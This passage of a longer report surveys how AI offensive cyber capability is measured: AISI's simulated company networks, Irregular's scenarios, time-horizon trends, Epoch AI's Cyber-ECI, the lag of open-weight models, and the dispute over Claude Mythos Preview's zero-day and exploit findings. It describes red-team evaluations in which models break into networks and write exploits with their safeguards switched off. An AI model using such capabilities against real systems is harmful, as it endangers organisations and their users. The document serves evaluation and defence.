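Results from older contests show more clearly what people could do without AI, but a new model may have seen the solutions in training. In a new contest, the model faces different opponents, many of them using AI, so a change in rank from one year to the next doesn't show how much the model has improved.

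## Simulated company networks

Testers can run one model after another on an identical cyber range, whereas a contest's tasks and opponents change every year. Ranges also combine the two main kinds of evidence. Each run is one long attack that testers can describe step by step, as in a demonstration, and repeated runs give a success rate, as in a benchmark.

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, one of the institute's researchers says it moved beyond CTF tasks because they were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models properly, and because they poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

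### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the 32-step range that would take a person about 20 hours, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI planted a route through it.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the attacker is a fairly ordinary agent that works from a machine with standard hacking tools. Its budget of 100 million tokens is far more than a model can process at once, so the harness condenses earlier work as it goes, and the model may lose details it needs later.

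Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model that AISI tested, averaged 16 and never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged only about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

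Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its success rate. It also succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. The tasks are different, but a lower rate on the range isn't surprising, because a single step the model can't get past ends the run.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. gentic.news gives GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, but a difference of one run is too small to matter.

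Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial equipment, has only seven steps, but the later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as it finished the 32-step range. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty because designers can count anything from a quick lookup to hours of research as one step.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so in April it concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models.

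### Zero Energy

AISI intended Zero Energy to be a much harder network. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the institute's earlier ranges, according to the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The NCSC helped review the security design.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three "forests" for the company's corporate, management and research systems. Each forest is a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, so an attacker who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the others. The company's administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

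AISI didn't plant a route through this network. If every model had failed, that might only have meant that the network was secure.

The models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research forest. To prove it, they had to recover the main administrator's password in the scrambled form Windows stored, which served as the flag does in a CTF task. AISI gave them the objective but no hints, and turned off internet access, so they couldn't look up published exploits.

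Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Engadget reported that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as the other and cost less than half as much.

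According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI wrote, "It was solved the first time we used it." Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, so people couldn't tell from the success rate that models were getting close. Average progress, which AISI reported for The Last Ones, is more useful for that.

AISI also saw the models behave in ways it had not seen on any earlier range. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired a broken one. AISI described this work as original and experimental security research, and it drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography.

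Some of the novelty may be due to the test, since the earlier ranges had a planted route and models had less need for original research. But Sol faced the same hardened network and never got through, which is good evidence that the newer models were better at this kind of work.

### How much a few runs can show

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If the model succeeds in 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. A model with a success rate at the lower end would get 3 or more successes in ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

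GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy. A model with success rate p succeeds 12 times in a row with probability p¹². Setting p¹² equal to 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.74, so Astra's true rate is probably above about 74%.

| Range and model | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview in April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, later Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
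| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower, later Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run seems fair, since the model didn't cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%.

The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version, but this could easily be chance. If the versions were equally good, a split of the 9 successes at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The gap between the first version's 3 successes and Opus 4.6's none could also be chance (p ≈ 0.21). The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because it also uses information from failed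 runs.

But luck is a very poor explanation for the gap between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, however many attempts Sol made. Even if Sol made only three attempts and was as good as Astra, the chance that all three failures in the combined 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

Testers would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost roughly $7,000, which is small compared with the cost of five months of building. Running them one after another would take nearly four weeks, so AISI would probably need several copies of the network.

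More runs would only show how much results vary by chance on the same network. Twelve successes on Zero Energy are evidence about only one fictional company, and a second company with different weaknesses might have stopped the model every time. The 74% therefore does not estimate what share of hardened companies GPT-6.2 Astra could break into.

### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

Repetition also can't correct a mistake that affects every run, such as Zero Energy's misconfigured router. The router let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise".

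Because of the mistake, the runs are very weak evidence that the models could have got in from outside. It weakens the evidence about what they could do once inside much less. The models still had no login details, and real attackers often get their first access by phishing or with a stolen account. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The lack of human or AI defenders is probably a bigger problem. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, long enough for a good security team to respond. The models' activity might well have been detectable, since GPT-6 Astra averaged only 52% on Irregular's separate evasion tasks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

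AISI also had to leave off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. One was Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Attackers often move through Windows networks by stealing such secrets, so leaving it off could have made the network noticeably easier to attack. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a company that installs updates promptly might have been harder to attack.

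The models' own safeguards were off too, so the success rate doesn't apply to someone using the public versions.

The goal was also narrow. Recovering one administrator's password data proves a high level of control, but a criminal might still have to find valuable files, copy them off the network or keep access for weeks.

Some of the differences could make real companies easier to attack. Zero Energy was a small network with no real users to trick. It also had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a large company and give an attacker more options, as staff do. Other differences could make real companies harder to attack. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations manage logins with cloud services, which might block some of the attacks that worked here. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and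 that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks on their own.

In response to the caveats, AISI said the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling." A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the models' performance. AISI also believed the models could do more than the test had shown because they behaved in unfamiliar ways.

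This is convincing as a claim about the models' ability. GPT-6.2 Astra won every time, so Zero Energy could not show how much harder a network the model could handle. But the models might succeed less often against real companies, because the router mistake and the lack of defenders both made the attack easier. AISI pointed out that a real attacker would have to get around the safeguards, gain access, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

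Despite the uncertainty, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges organisations to review their old risk assessments.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses ten scenarios, so a model's score depends less on the weaknesses of one network. Its designers start with real incidents and work out which decisions the attackers made and what limited them. They turn these decisions and limits into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. Then they build a new environment, which they keep private, around the tree.

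The scenarios include some things that AISI's ranges lack. Simulated employees respond to attempts to trick them, and some are more careful than others. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in meeting recordings. Monitoring tools react to the attacker's actions. These features should make the scenarios more realistic, but the employees and defences are Irregular's guesses about how real ones behave.

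Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, more than twice Sol's 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the tenth counts as zero, Astra averaged about 66% on the other nine, so it still failed about a third of the time on scenarios it could solve.

Sol's results support Irregular's view that short tasks can hide difficulties with planning and recovering from mistakes. Sol was only 6 points behind Astra on Irregular's short network-attack tasks, but 32 points behind on the long scenarios. The gap on the short tasks may be smaller partly because Sol scored 94% on them, which left little room for Astra to do better.

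Both sources found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol at long attacks. The models' success rates differ between the sources, as one would expect from different tests. Sol completed some of Irregular's scenarios but never solved Zero Energy, while Astra always solved Zero Energy but failed about 41% of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios. Neither model's success rate on one test is a measure of its general ability to break into companies.

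Ten scenarios are also a small sample, and Irregular chose which incidents to use rather than selecting them at random. Even with a random selection from all attacks of this kind, solving nine of ten would be compatible with being able to solve anywhere from roughly 55% to nearly all of them.

Irregular also wants CyScenarioBench to show whether models could guide novices through a whole attack, but measuring that would require tests with actual novices.

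### Scoring the difficulty of a long attack

A success rate is easier to interpret when readers know how hard the attack was. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company proposes a way to score this before any model attempts the scenario. Its experts rate each step from 0 to 10 on five skills: finding flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, staying hidden and deceiving people. They combine these into one score for the step, then combine the steps using

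scenario score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps and P is a separate rating for how much planning and coordination the whole attack takes.

The exponentials give the hardest steps most of the weight, but easier steps still add to the score. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step spying operation based on the methods of APT29, a group widely linked to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step scores only 3.4, which counts as easy. The whole scenario scores 5.4, in the medium range, which is suitable for an experienced researcher. Planning contributes about 0.8 points of the total.

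Under the formula, a short attack like Cooling Tower could also be harder than a long one like The Last Ones. For example, using invented scores and ignoring planning, 32 steps rated 3.0 each come to about 6.4, while seven steps rated 5.0 each come to about 6.9.

SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people. Irregular acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, although it gives written guidelines for each level and has colleagues review the ratings. Like FrontierCyber's difficulty labels, the ratings may not match what is difficult for AI. The step-by-step scores are therefore probably more useful than the total, because testers can compare them with where a model gets stuck.

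## Turning scores into a trend

To measure how fast AI is improving at hacking, testers need to put models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark can rarely do this for long. Cybench separated the models of 2024 well but no longer separates the best ones, and most of those older models would probably have scored near zero on ExploitGym.

Researchers get around this in two ways. A time horizon uses the time people need for a task as the scale, so any task that someone has timed can go on it. For a capability index, researchers use only the scores themselves to estimate which tests are hard and which models are good.

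### How a time horizon works

METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method in 2025 for software engineering. Testers time skilled people on each task, or estimate the time, and then run a model on the whole set. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and testers describe the decline with a curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is equivalent to ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(ln h − ln t), which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time.

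Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 4, a factor of 16, while the tasks get 16 times longer, so k is 1. The odds are even at one hour, which is the model's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

With k = 0.5, the same one-hour 50% horizon would correspond to an 80% horizon of less than four minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

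*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) traces the curve to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. METR's contribution was to measure a question's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

Researchers plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

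### Six minutes or an hour

Peters applied the method to 552 tasks from five sets. The tasks ranged from typing a short command to solving a contest problem that took the fastest team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019.

Petrov and Volkov got a very different answer when they analyzed Cyber Apocalypse, the March 2025 contest. They estimated that AI agents could solve half of the tasks that took people about an hour.

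Much of this tenfold gap probably comes from whose time the researchers counted. Peters based the times for the harder tasks on the first team in the world to solve them. Petrov and Volkov used a median participant's time from opening a task to submitting the flag. They also tried counting different shares of the top teams as experts, and the estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude. The agents also differed. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls.

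Peters was open about the weaknesses. A software engineer rather than a security professional had estimated most of the human times, with AI help. OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3, which Peters put down to noise.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) announced a follow-up with Jack Payne. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published the follow-up, which drew on ten security professionals, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes the main results. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024.

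The long-run doubling time had risen from five months to 9.8, though both studies start with GPT-2 in 2019. Much of the change seems to come from where each study's trend puts GPT-2. If the horizon doubled every five months and reached six minutes in mid-2025, GPT-2's horizon would have been about 0.03 seconds, which is shorter than any task Peters used. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's value for GPT-2 as 30 seconds. The recent doubling time is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how a study scores GPT-2, which could barely write a command.

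### AISI's revision

AISI uses its own suite of short tasks and reports the 80% horizon. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model gets 2.5 million tokens for each.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then landed well above both trend lines. In May, AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

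| Estimate | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, May 2025 | About 1 hour at 50% | – |
| Peters, mid-2025 | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months since 2019 |
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | – | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, reported April 2026 | 3.1–3.2 hours at 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

The revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 matters a lot for planning. With an 8-month doubling time, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in one year and 8-fold in two, compared with 5.9-fold and 34-fold at 4.7 months. A line of models that starts with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would take more than three years to reach eight hours at the slower rate, and a little under two at the faster one.

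AISI calls the revision an acceleration, which is probably right, though some of the apparent speedup may come from the choice of period. Lyptus's two figures show how much this choice can matter, since they come from the same study and differ only in which models they include. AISI's faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, because leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

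METR's results for software imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. This is decent independent support because the tasks are different, but many of the models are the same, and hacking and software work rely on many of the same skills.

### How far to trust the doubling times

Human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. But if every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the horizons are too, and the doubling time doesn't change.

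Errors that grow with the length of the task change the doubling time. Suppose testers are right about one-minute tasks but record four-hour tasks as taking two hours, with the error growing steadily in between. The corrected doubling time would be about 4.1 months instead of 4.7. So being off by a factor of two on four-hour tasks has a fairly small effect on the trend.

A more basic problem is that the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Models easily do some tasks that take people hours and fail at others that take minutes. The horizon is an average over whatever mix of tasks the testers chose.

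The token limit has a larger effect. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million tokens to 10 million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

AISI keeps its token limit fixed so that it can compare models over time. This is reasonable, but extra tokens help recent models much more than older ones. Older models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens rarely changed AISI's results. A fixed low limit therefore probably makes the trend look slower than it is for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

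Even the longest tasks are too short to find the limits of some models, and this is the hardest problem to get around. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

When a model succeeds at every task, raising the horizon h always makes the curve fit better, so the data give a lower limit on h but no upper limit. The lower limit is also uncertain. If we treat the six tasks as a random sample of long hacking tasks, solving all six shows only that the model's success rate on such tasks is probably above about 54%.

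To fix this, AISI needs longer tasks and measurements of how long people take to do them. Lifting the token limit wouldn't work, because success rates would then be too high to calculate horizons. AISI doesn't use its cyber ranges for this because it had only two in May.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for models that answer without any written reasoning, using 43 benchmarks in several fields. An exponential curve explained 87% of the variation and a hyperbolic one 82%. The two curves fit the past almost equally well but imply very different futures, because a hyperbolic trend keeps speeding up and reaches infinity at a finite date. *Think Fast* also gives doubling times for four groups of tasks, one of which combines software and hacking. These range from 246 to 387 days, and the paper describes them all as highly noisy.

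AISI says its curve is not a prediction. In December 2026, after the Astra models had solved Zero Energy, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems a fair description of the past eight months, but solving a range isn't enough to calculate a new doubling time.

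### How a capability index works

A capability index does without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers AI in general. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Time horizons use the same S-shaped curve, but they measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, while D is estimated from the models' scores.

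In an example with three models and two benchmarks, both with α = 1, model A scores 50% on the old benchmark. Model B scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. Model C was tested only on the new one and scores 88%. A score of 88% puts a model about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so B is about 2 units above A, and C is about 2 units above B. The method therefore places C about 4 units above A, though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. It also predicts that C would score about 98% on the old benchmark.

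B is the only link in this example, so a fluke in B's scores would also shift C. Real data have many links. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one easy benchmark to zero and its slope to one.

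They also compared the ability scores with METR's time horizons for the same models and found that the scores explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By their conversion, the leading models' progress of 0.55 units a year means that horizons grow about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months. The two methods have very different weaknesses but give similar rates of progress for AI in general, so it is less likely that either rate is an artifact of its method.

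### What goes into the Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI adapted this method to hacking in June 2026. For its Cyber-ECI, it gathered about fifteen sets of tests, including AISI's short tasks and ranges, Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and private tests from several companies.

The sources count success differently. Most report the average over single attempts, but OpenAI's ranges allow 16 attempts and an Anthropic test on digital contracts allows eight. This matters less when every model gets the same rule on a benchmark, because the method then treats a benchmark with a generous rule as easier. It would matter if different models got different rules. Where OpenAI changed the set-up of its CTF tasks, Epoch AI entered the old and new versions as separate benchmarks.

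The formula assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%, so Epoch AI adjusts the scores for each benchmark's ceiling before fitting the formula. For ExploitGym, any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

The ceiling matters more for benchmarks on which models score close to it. If α = 1, GPT-5.5-Cyber's adjusted score of 90% on CyberGym puts its ability 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. If the true ceiling were 88% instead of 95%, the adjusted score would be 97% and the gap would be 3.6 units. But such scores have little influence on the fitted ability, because near the top of the curve a large change in ability hardly changes the score. The ability estimate then has to come from other benchmarks.

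Epoch AI therefore requires results on at least two benchmarks in a field before it gives a model an index for that field. One version of its rules counts only scores between 5% and 95%.

The index depends heavily on which benchmarks exist. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal at first, partly because many tests were close to saturated. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. With ExploitBench and ExploitGym included, the index puts the stronger April version about seven months ahead of trend and clearly ahead of GPT-5.5.

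Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Scores near zero show that a test is hard but not how hard. A new model's index score can therefore change later, when stronger models take the same tests, even if nobody retests the original model.

The trend also depends on how Epoch AI groups the tasks. Epoch AI counts each of AISI's four difficulty levels as a separate benchmark. It considered doing the same with each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, but decided against it because that would have given a lot of weight to one part of one browser.

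Most of the tests in Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI measure whether a model can exploit a flaw. Only one is explicitly about defence, and when Epoch AI built the index there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. A model that got much better at finding flaws but no better at exploiting them would hardly score higher on the index. The time horizons share this weakness to some extent, since CTF tasks usually contain a flaw planted to be found.

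Using a single number for each model also means assuming that models differ only in how good they are overall. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Models probably have different strengths within hacking too. For example, GPT-6 Astra did very well on exploitation tasks but failed about half of the evasion tasks.

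The main advantage of an index is that it can include a harder test as soon as enough models have taken it. Irregular's FrontierCyber can't be used for a time horizon, because nobody knows the solutions in advance and it would be very hard to estimate how long a person would need, but it can still be included in an index.

The two methods also draw on some of the same tasks, so they are not fully independent. Peters's horizons and the Cyber-ECI both use Cybench, and the Cyber-ECI also uses Lyptus's results on two other sets of tasks. If models have memorised those tasks, both trends are affected.

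### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards. How soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones therefore affects how long defenders have to prepare.

Researchers measure how many months an open model is behind closed models by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the time between the two releases. Lyptus found that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind. Lyptus's doubling time is also 5.7 months, so on the trend this lag corresponds to a horizon half as long.

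AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

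In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) used the Cyber-ECI to assess the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Open model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, reported April 2026 | GLM-5 | Timed hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
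| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber-ECI | 6–7 months |

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened. AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 are almost as far apart as any in the table. AISI trusts the figure from short tasks more than the one from ranges, because it has many short tasks and few ranges.

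After a jump in capability, the gap in months also grows by a month every month until an open model makes the same jump. GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview, but AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's larger advance.

Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 can now carry out the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge. Its finding is compatible with Lee and Barry's slightly longer gap, since a model can carry out the same kind of attack but succeed less often.

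The gap seems larger in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months on the general index from January to May 2026. That was before GLM-5.3, so timing could explain some of the difference.

A gap measured in months also leaves out price. A full-length run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may be better off with a model that is five months behind and about 45 times cheaper.

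## Claude Mythos Preview: one model judged by both kinds of evidence

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, arguing that wider access would be dangerous. It supported this mainly with demonstrations. Over the next two months, sceptics responded with benchmark scores and demonstrations of their own. Part of the disagreement came from treating finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits as one ability, when the evidence of a jump in ability was much stronger for writing exploits.

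### What Anthropic reported

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using the model to look for zero-days in real software. They gave it a program and its source code in a container without internet access, and a prompt that amounted to "please find a vulnerability". The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a serious bug. It then focused on one file in each of several separate runs, and in a final run it judged whether the reported bugs were real and important.

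They describe three of the resulting finds in detail:

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Size and cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, a widely used video library | 16 years | Crash the program; anything more would be hard | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
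| FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers | 17 years | Take full control of a file server without logging in | Several hours; no cost given |

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches also found other flaws, so the cost of each search covers more than one flaw. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

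People chose the software, built the harness, wrote the prompt and checked the results, but they didn't steer the model in between. Anthropic said the same of nearly all the thousands of zero-days the model had found. Researchers helped more with the browser attacks. After the model found and combined the first flaws alone, they worked with it to make the attacks more serious.

The FreeBSD case is the most impressive of the three because the model also wrote the exploit. An older model could do part of this. According to the security blog flyingpenguin, outside researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write two working exploits for the same flaw in about four hours, after the flaw became public but before the announcement. Carlini and colleagues mention this work and say that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance, while Mythos Preview did not.

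They also report that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but couldn't turn any of them into a working attack. It did write attacks that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it.

Two comparisons with older models are arguably more informative than the showcase flaws. In one, the models tried to exploit known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and nearly succeeded another 29 times. In the other, each model made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6's best result was the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of the program's execution,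 on ten fully patched targets.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some of the reports instead. Once those reports are public, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that the reports existed in April, but not that the flaws are serious.

### The charge of marketing

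Within a week, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. (Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for partners to use the model to secure software.) In an interview that month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (2026), he said that many smaller models were just as capable.

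Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, was more cautious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but admitted he hadn't used it. He mainly wanted governments to oversee such releases, so that the public wouldn't have to depend on the judgement of individual chief executives.

Anthropic benefited from the attention, but the advance could still be real. In his first post, Schneier accepts that the new models write effective exploits without human involvement. The disagreement was about finding flaws, where Schneier relied on tests by AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, notes that Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

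### Small models and the showcase flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, describes giving eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function and some explanation of its purpose. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. It depends on a comparison that goes wrong when two numbers are extremely far apart, and Fort prompted the models to consider that kind of error. One model explained the flaw fully and another came close.

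Fort showed the models the relevant code, but Mythos Preview had to find it in a whole operating system. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on how well these models would do if they had to search for the code themselves.

After publication, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code and got 12 false alarms in 18 runs. Three of the models reported a vulnerability every time on both the original and the repaired code. They had explained the original flaw correctly, but someone who didn't already know which version was faulty couldn't have found out from their reports.

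Two other security companies tried a harder version of the test, in which the model got the whole file. They reached opposite conclusions:

- Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that five models, each with eight runs per flaw, never produced the complete correct finding. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. When it got only the faulty function, it identified most of the problem in seven runs and all of it in one.
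- Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both flaws in three runs out of three. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time and the OpenBSD flaw never.

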